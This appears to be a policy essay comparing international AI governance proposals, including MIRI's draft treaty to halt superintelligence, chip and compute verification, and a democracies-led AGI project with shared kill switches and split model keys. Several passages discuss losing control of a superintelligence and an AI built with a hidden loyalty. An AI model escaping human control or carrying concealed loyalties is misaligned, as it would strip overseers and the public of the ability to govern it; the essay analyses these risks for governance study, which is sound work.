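No international agreement in force limits which AI systems a country may build. The most detailed proposal for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles that would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control it. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the halt, but acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to agree to it.

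### Limits on training, chips and research

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. They could admit other countries to the council later. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the detailed rules.

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
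|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training, which may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide margin of safety because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They set a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models, since many of these are already on people's computers and no government could recover every copy.

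Anyone who owned a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Owners could still use the chips for permitted work, such as running existing chatbots. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller group could not easily break the upper limit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger groups. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and member countries would need special permission to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

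These limits would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, on training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research on the prohibited list. Research on specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

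A country that suspected another of cheating could request a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. Members would protect people who reported violations and offer them asylum. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the others would normally start with sanctions, but they could go on to cyberattacks, seizure of chips or air strikes. All members would agree in advance not to treat such measures as aggression.

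The rule on challenge inspections has a serious weakness. The council must approve each inspection unanimously, so China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one at home. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. The draft would let China and the United States keep using satellites and spies to check on each other, but neither could inspect a suspicious building in the other country without that country's consent.

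### A treaty that would let development continue

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would let companies keep building more powerful models under supervision. It would apply above a threshold of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Auditors would examine each model and how its developer protected against theft and managed risks. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

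A government could sign this treaty more easily, because it would not have to give up more capable AI. But the treaty would work only if auditors could tell when a model was dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. The existing network of institutes also has no power to pause anything, and China does not belong to it.

The choice between the two treaties depends largely on whether testing will improve in time. Scher and colleagues reject supervised development because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligence safe. If they are right, an auditor could approve a model that turns out to be deadly. If reliable tests arrive in time, the conditional treaty would be much better, since it would let people benefit from safe models that MIRI's draft would ban.

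Proposals also differ on where to set the threshold. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range.

### What inspectors could check today

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare, and that nobody is hiding another one. The methods available for this are at very different stages:

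| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Who owns the chips | Usable now, with gaps |
| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now, but needs governments' consent |
| Informants, interviews and intelligence | Secret sites and banned research | Usable now, with uncertain results |
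| Devices attached to chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Needs more research and testing |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what chips did | Needs more research and testing |

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone in a site with 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts. Smaller sites are harder to find, but they take longer to break the limit:

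| H100 chips | Power for the chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.07 megawatts | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |

A government could disguise a data centre as another facility that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that inspectors could not rule it out with full confidence. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough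 for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each, if someone could gather the chips unnoticed.

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they may not know what the chips are doing. With current methods, chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running one, so inspectors could require slow connections between them to hinder training. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Baker and colleagues think network monitors and power sensors could eventually make such checks reliable, but expect that cheats could evade the checks until researchers solve several technical problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that secure tracking devices on chips were at least two years away, but that physical tracking could begin immediately if governments allowed it.

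Relying on informants requires no new technology, but the informants have to know about the violation. A secret AI project could tell most of its staff that they were working on weather forecasts. The Soviet biological weapons programme also gave most of its staff a cover story.

Banned research would be the hardest violation to find, because a few people might work on a new method with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview many of them and track where they worked, but might miss a small team that had never worked for those companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check a research ban. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits, which isn't evidence that any of them works.

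### When better algorithms replace chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement dated 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the growth in AI capabilities in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

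backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that the strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. That is a fair correction, but better algorithms will keep lowering the requirement.

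Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. A month later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that it had recently been falling by a factor of 16 to 60. It expected a factor of about 20 over the following year, but thought anything from 2 to 200 was plausible. The difference matters a great deal:

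| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what took 10²⁶ | Time until one chip achieves what took 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | 11 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 8 months |

If efficiency improved 20-fold each year, the training limit would allow models like those of 2026 within about 18 months. To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to start monitoring individual chips even sooner.

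Kaplan's statement is a bigger problem for agreements that limit only compute than for MIRI's draft, which also restricts research. A rival plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public. According to backslashN, the plan assumes that governments could monitor every group of chips large enough to make dangerous use of that research. This assumption looks much weaker if small, hidden groups of chips might be enough. MIRI's draft avoids the problem only if governments can enforce its research ban.

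Limits on chips would still slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If an agreement cut research compute to a hundredth of its current level and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 13 percent of its earlier speed. A field that had been getting 20 times more efficient each year would then get only about 1.5 times more efficient each year.

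But AI can increase the supply of research labour. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, these seemed unable to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That assumption is out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, which is still a lot. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how companies trained them.

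A different kind of limit could take algorithms into account. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. They would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in later training, such as how to solve science problems. A foreign inspector would also need access to the model itself to measure loss, which a government might resist even more than a count of its chips.

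### When cheating pays

Two rivals do not have to trust each other to keep an agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each side if it is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. A simple calculation shows how much detection this might take:

expected value of cheating = gain − (chance of detection × penalty)

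Suppose a government would gain 20 by cheating and would suffer a penalty of 100 if others found out. It does better to comply only if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. The chances below are invented:

| Country | Chance of detection | Expected value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Closed state, no inspectors | 10% | +10 |
| Closed state, with inspectors and chip tracking | 40% | −20 |
| Open state, no inspectors | 31% | −11 |
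| Open state, with inspectors and chip tracking | 54% | −34 |

In the closed state without inspectors, foreign intelligence has only a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, so the state will cheat. Inspectors and chip tracking raise the chance to 40 percent, enough that cheating is no longer worth the risk. In the open state, foreign intelligence has the same 10 percent chance, a free press has another 10 percent chance, and whistleblowers have a 15 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three miss the violation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 69 percent, so the chance of detection is about 31 percent even without inspectors.

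Rivals can verify some of an open state's compliance without inspections. The United States would therefore need intrusive inspections in China more than China would need them in the United States, but China would probably refuse an agreement with one-sided inspections. Inspections would also harm China more, because of the trade-off between openness and security that made Soviet leaders resist them.

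The result depends heavily on the gain and the penalty. A leader who thought that superintelligence would bring lasting military superiority might value cheating at 60 instead of 20. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 60 percent to deter cheating, and even the open state with inspectors would fall short of that. If a leader expected only mild sanctions, with a penalty of 50, deterring cheating for a gain of 20 would require more than a 40 percent chance of detection, so inspectors and chip tracking would no longer reliably deter the closed state. Detection must also come early, because a country that already had a superintelligence might not fear any punishment.

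The military penalty is especially doubtful for the United States and China, which would run the agreement. Each might believe that the other would bomb a secret data centre in a small state, but because both have nuclear weapons, each could reasonably doubt that the other would bomb one on its own territory. The draft's military provisions would therefore be most credible against the countries with the least power over its rules.

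### Which governments could sign and comply

China could impose the research restrictions quickly, since it already makes companies register their chatbots and no independent court could block a ban. It would find other parts of the draft much harder to accept, because they give Chinese citizens the right to report secret government projects to foreigners and require the government to promise not to imprison those who do or punish their families. A closed autocracy could sign such a promise, but people who knew about a violation would have good reason not to trust it.

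The research restrictions would probably face legal challenges in the United States. American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this secrecy was constitutional. A ban on publishing AI research would affect many more people. Two thirds of the Senate would also have to approve a treaty that put Chinese inspectors inside American data centres.

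A later American president could withdraw, as presidents have from other agreements. The draft requires a departing country to provide twelve months' notice and to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would strongly discourage leaving, but only if the other members could enforce it. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches that let them permanently disable each other's chips. Both governments would be reluctant to give their main rival that power.

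Other countries could propose amendments, but only the council could adopt them, so the United States and China could change the agreement for everyone. A small state might still join to get AI chips, regardless of its regime type. Unless they also got seats on the council, larger democracies such as France or Japan would be giving control over an important industry to two foreign governments, one of them a closed autocracy.

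Neither China nor the United States seems close to accepting a halt. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, but the journal did not call for slowing down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. A halt might seem to do that, because American companies would keep the best existing models. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their draft's drawbacks. Each government could therefore see a halt as a concession to the other.

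### The effect on civil liberties

The rules on chips would at first have little effect on most people's freedom. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and democracies already put inspectors in private businesses. The United States, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But if the research ban failed, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible. Controlling how people use existing models could be just as intrusive, since officials might need to know what people ask the models to do.

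The research restrictions would threaten civil liberties from the start. Each government would have to punish people who did prohibited research, and officials from the United States and China could interview researchers and monitor where they worked. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

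In an emergency, the head of the technical body could expand the list of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse unless the council approved it within 30 days. Other members' legislatures would have no vote on it. Removing a restriction could be harder because either the United States or China could veto it, so a future US Congress might need China's consent to make a field of research legal again.

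A government could also abuse these powers at home. If it already prosecuted its critics selectively, it could search an opposition group's offices for unregistered chips or classify an unfriendly scientist's work as restricted. The agreement would not limit surveillance that relied on existing models or specialised systems such as facial recognition.

Scher and colleagues propose to limit these dangers by defining the powers narrowly, making their use transparent and having several countries share control. Inspectors would have to protect secret information, and governments could supervise interviews with their own researchers. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could centralise information and power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, use technology that protects confidential data, and require several parties to approve any enforcement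 through the chips.

The guardrails that Baker and colleagues suggest would be hard to combine with MIRI's draft. If verification covered only groups of thousands of chips, most groups of 16 to 1,000 chips would go unchecked, and better algorithms may make those smaller groups dangerous. Shared control would also offer little protection while the council had only two members, neither of which V-Dem currently rates as a liberal democracy.

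The main defence of the draft is that the alternative could be worse. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power. This is a strong argument for accepting some loss of liberty if superintelligence is close, but a weaker one for giving governments every power in the draft. A country could halt large training runs while still requiring a court order for searches and making research bans expire unless its legislature renewed them.

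The whistleblower rules could also do more to protect liberty. They cover people who give information to the coalition or a member government, but not people who go to a newspaper. In a country whose government was cheating, a reporter might be the safest person to tell. Protecting people who talk to the press would make violations easier to detect and give citizens a way to expose officials who abused the agreement.

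## A joint AI project run by democracies

MIRI's draft would put the United States and China jointly in charge of a halt. Other proposals would admit only like-minded states and have them build the most powerful AI first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

### Amodei's coalition

Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and worried that it would improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build up its AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become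 isolated, until they were better off accepting the benefits than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also shows a danger in the plan, which is that whatever a coalition gives a friendly government will pass to the next one. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967, and twelve years later a revolution overthrew the shah.

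In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained why he thought democracies had to hurry. He shared the fear that AI would free autocrats from relying on people who might refuse orders. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and democracies with advanced AI as the second. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He therefore ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home but would allow autonomous weapons under strict controls.

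In Amodei's newest version of the coalition, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, so a government's use of AI would eventually matter more than how it came to power. Amodei did not propose voting rules or a way to remove a member.

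Amodei has a commercial interest in this plan, since export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A bigger problem is that controlling chips may not produce a large lead. He wrote in January that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, yet by August the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. A lead of a few months would give military superiority only if AI research became much faster.

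### The Intelsat model

Forethought has done more to work out how such a coalition might govern itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks to the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that the most capable people can.)

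In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system serving only rich countries. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. The negotiations took only two years, partly because the founders signed an interim agreement that left the hardest questions for later. By 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent.

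Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with about 60 percent, and a cap on new members' votes ensured that it would keep more than half. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. For budgets, this requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so with their support the United States could then pass a budget even if every European member opposed it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

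The Soviet Union initially stayed out of Intelsat. Most of its long-distance calls were domestic, so it had little use for an international system and would have had little influence under voting based on use. Its rival system, Intersputnik, launched in 1971 but remained small, and the Soviet Union joined Intelsat only as the Cold War was ending. The Soviet government could tolerate staying out because a telephone network did not threaten its survival, but China could not assume the same about a rival's superintelligence.

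American control declined as planned. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could have no more than 40 percent of the votes. Comsat, the American company that had run the system, lost that role by 1979. The United States accepted these terms because it had already made the decisions it cared about most, such as what type of satellite to use, and because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to give up control.

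Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will share control of an important technology when it benefits from doing so. But Spain was a founding member under the dictator Francisco Franco, so Intelsat is poor evidence about democracies in particular.

### A draft charter for an AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need the project's permission to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used less than a tenth of that to train most of its 2026 models, so the project would have to lower the limit to come close to a monopoly.

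Countries outside the project that respected its limits would receive some of the profits, access to its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that did not respect the limits from AI-related trade. China could join later, but not as a founder. Forethought would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

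The shares would be divided like this:

| Owner | Share | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly specified |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries can, companies cannot |

The United States would have 52 percent of the vote, so it could decide most questions alone, since they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67 percent, barely enough to pass one. The United States could block any major decision, because all the other members combined would fall short of two thirds.

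The United States might even be able to make major decisions alone, including rewriting the treaty. If companies bought all 23 percent, and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5 percent. Forethought's summary prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to consent, but its draft treaty omits that condition. Forethought expects many details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to fix.

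The United States' allies have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers cannot currently replace, and the allies could threaten to withhold such equipment unless the United States shared control. They would have to act together and early, because the threat would be much weaker once the United States had enough chips to build AGI.

### Is the race worth winning?

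*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race for superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The paper accepts two assumptions that racers make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. It identifies three dangers that follow from those assumptions.

The first is war, because a nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. Preventing China from stealing the project's research would protect the coalition's lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

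The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system would probably have to improve very quickly to overpower every other military, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. The third danger is the loss of democracy at home, since whoever controlled such a system could use it to stage a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", although many people treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. The two differ in how well a state does by racing alone. The table shows the payoffs to one of two states. The numbers for the trust dilemma are Katzke and Futerman's, and those for the prisoner's dilemma are invented for comparison.

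| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| This state races and its rival holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 1 when they could have had 10. In the trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. It should race only if it expects the rival to race. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then:

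value of holding back = 10p

value of racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, two states would need very little trust to avoid a race. But if racing alone were worth 9, p would have to be above 50 percent. The argument therefore depends on the three dangers making victory almost worthless, but Amodei clearly thinks a democratic victory would be worth a great deal.

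The payoffs may also depend on regime type. Losing democracy would harm an elected government, but not a ruler who already governs without elections. China's leaders might therefore see more value in winning than Katzke and Futerman assume. They would still have reason to fear war and losing control of the AI, and an autocrat might also fear whoever ran the project for him.

### Exclusion and delay

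A coalition that openly seeks permanent superiority gives the states it excludes a reason to race. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that outsiders might steal the project's models, attack its data centres, or neglect safety to catch up. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests.

Forethought proposes offering outsiders large benefits and credible assurances. The assurances are harder to provide, because China would have to believe that a coalition with overwhelming military power would keep a promise to respect China's sovereignty, even though China would have no way to punish a breach. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" is unlikely to reassure the Chinese Communist Party, which regards the Soviet collapse as a catastrophe to avoid.

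The coalition's supporters reply that waiting does not stop an autocracy from taking the lead. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an example. Suppose American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, but that if they don't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will choose to build it.

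Another option is an agreement with inspections. If it could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent, holding back would become the safer choice. Much of the disagreement is about whether inspectors could achieve that. Katzke and Futerman were optimistic because they expected a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, though they acknowledged that better algorithms could make inspection harder. Algorithms have improved quickly, so their case for restraint is weaker than it was in 2024, but their warning about war and loss of control does not depend on the size of the data centres.

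A coalition could also use its lead to slow down. Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead that it could pause for months at dangerous moments. This is a good reason to want a lead only if the members agree in advance on what would make them pause, because otherwise a rival close behind would always be a reason to continue.

### Hungary and the unanimity rule

A coalition of democracies also needs a way to deal with a member that stops being democratic. The European Union's experience with Hungary shows how a badly designed rule can fail.

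Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty allows governments to suspend a member's voting rights if it seriously and persistently violates values such as democracy and the rule of law. The leaders of all the other member states must first agree that the violation exists. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in 2018 over concerns about courts, corruption, press freedom and basic rights under Viktor Orbán, according to tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026). Hungary and Poland, which faced its own Article 7 procedure, promised to protect each other.

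The EU never suspended Hungary's vote, even after V-Dem classified the country as an electoral autocracy. Hungarian voters removed Orbán in 2026. The centre-right EPP Group argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer violates EU values. By September the European Parliament was preparing to end the Article 7 procedure, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026), but Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported resistance in December.

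Withholding money worked better than threatening to suspend Hungary's vote. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds under a rule that did not require unanimity. Hungary changed some of its laws on the courts, partly to unlock other EU money. But it could still veto EU decisions on Ukraine. In December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion the day before a summit on Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions, while critics thought the Commission was buying Orbán's cooperation.

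### Voting, access and exit

In an AI project with nine members, eight could vote on whether to cut off the ninth. The choice of rule would make a large difference:

| Rule | Votes needed to cut off access | Allies the accused member needs to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| All other members must agree to suspend | 8 | 1 |
| Two thirds must agree to suspend | 6 | 3 |
| Access ends every few months unless two thirds renew it | 3 | 6 |

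Under the EU's rule, one ally can protect a member from suspension. If access had to be renewed regularly, a member would instead lose access to new models unless most of the others actively supported it. The drawback is that any three members could threaten to cut off another in an unrelated dispute, much as Orbán used his veto. A sensible compromise would let a two-thirds vote suspend a member's access to the most dangerous systems. Neither that member nor any other member under investigation could vote.

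The project would also need to define a violation. V-Dem's ratings are useful evidence, but a government threatened with expulsion would dispute them, and strictly requiring members to be rated liberal democracies would exclude the United States and Britain. Specific acts would be easier to judge. Cancelling a national election, defying a final court ruling or using the project's AI for mass surveillance at home could trigger a temporary suspension, which the members would have to confirm.

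Voting rules based on investment shares could not restrain the United States. Forethought's draft has no procedure for suspending a member, and enforcing the agreement requires a two-thirds vote, which the United States could block. Each member would need one vote on suspensions, regardless of its investment. American leaders might reject such a rule, but without it the project could discipline New Zealand, though not the United States, which has the most power to abuse AI.

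The draft has no exit rules, though it would place half of the project's computing power in the United States. Before leaving, a member should have to give notice, stop using the project's models and let the others disable any shared data centres on its territory. Otherwise a government that expected to be suspended could resign and keep the models and data centres.

### Who could capture the winner?

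If the project succeeded, it might become more powerful than the governments that created it. Forethought argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its governing board would decide what values the AI had and whom it obeyed, and no outside army could overrule the board. This is less likely if progress is slow or rivals stay close behind.

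Forethought thinks that sharing control among several democracies would make an autocratic takeover less likely, because the other governments could oppose one that became authoritarian. But the nine founding countries contain only about 9 percent of the world's people. Forethought replies that extending control from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than extending it from there to all of humanity. That is a good argument against a dictator, but it is less reassuring to people in India or Nigeria. Their governments could join later and buy votes, but they would need more than 1 percent of the investment to get a seat on the board. The United States could still outvote everyone else on most questions.

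Technical controls could make it harder for one member to seize the project. Forethought suggests two:

- Every founder would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.
- The project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

Dividing the model would protect it from theft while it was not in use. To run a model, however, a data centre normally needs a complete, working copy, so an American president could wait for the other members to unlock the model and then send troops to the data centres on American soil. The switches are meant to prevent this, but they must work without the host country's cooperation, and quickly, since a superintelligence might help the president remove them.

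The number of members needed to use a switch also matters. If one is enough, a single government could sabotage the project or blackmail the others. If six of the nine must agree, the United States would need only three other members on its side to block the switch's use. One solution is to let any two members pause the system for a few days while the rest decide what to do. That would allow some unnecessary pauses, but these are much less dangerous than a successful seizure.

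Dividing control among states would not protect against their leaders acting together. Nine heads of government sharing an obedient superintelligence would still be a very small group, and each could use it to escape oversight by the legislature or courts at home. Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button" and suggests involving branches of government other than the executive. For example, each country could give one of its keys to a legislative committee that includes opposition members, so that a president or prime minister could not unlock the system alone.

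None of these keys would help if the company that built the AI had given it a hidden loyalty, so the members would also need their own inspectors. With several competing developers, inspectors could use one company's AI to examine another's, but a single project might have no comparable AI to use. This is one reason to doubt that democracies should merge their efforts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power.

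The draft treaty would expire five years after the project built AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, and the members would then negotiate a permanent arrangement. This would avoid deciding in haste how the world is to be governed. The United States kept a similar promise to renegotiate Intelsat, but its allies were becoming stronger at the time and satellites could not keep anyone in power. The leaders of a successful AI project would have to give up control when nobody could force them to, so their promise to do so would be no more credible than the elite's promise in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.
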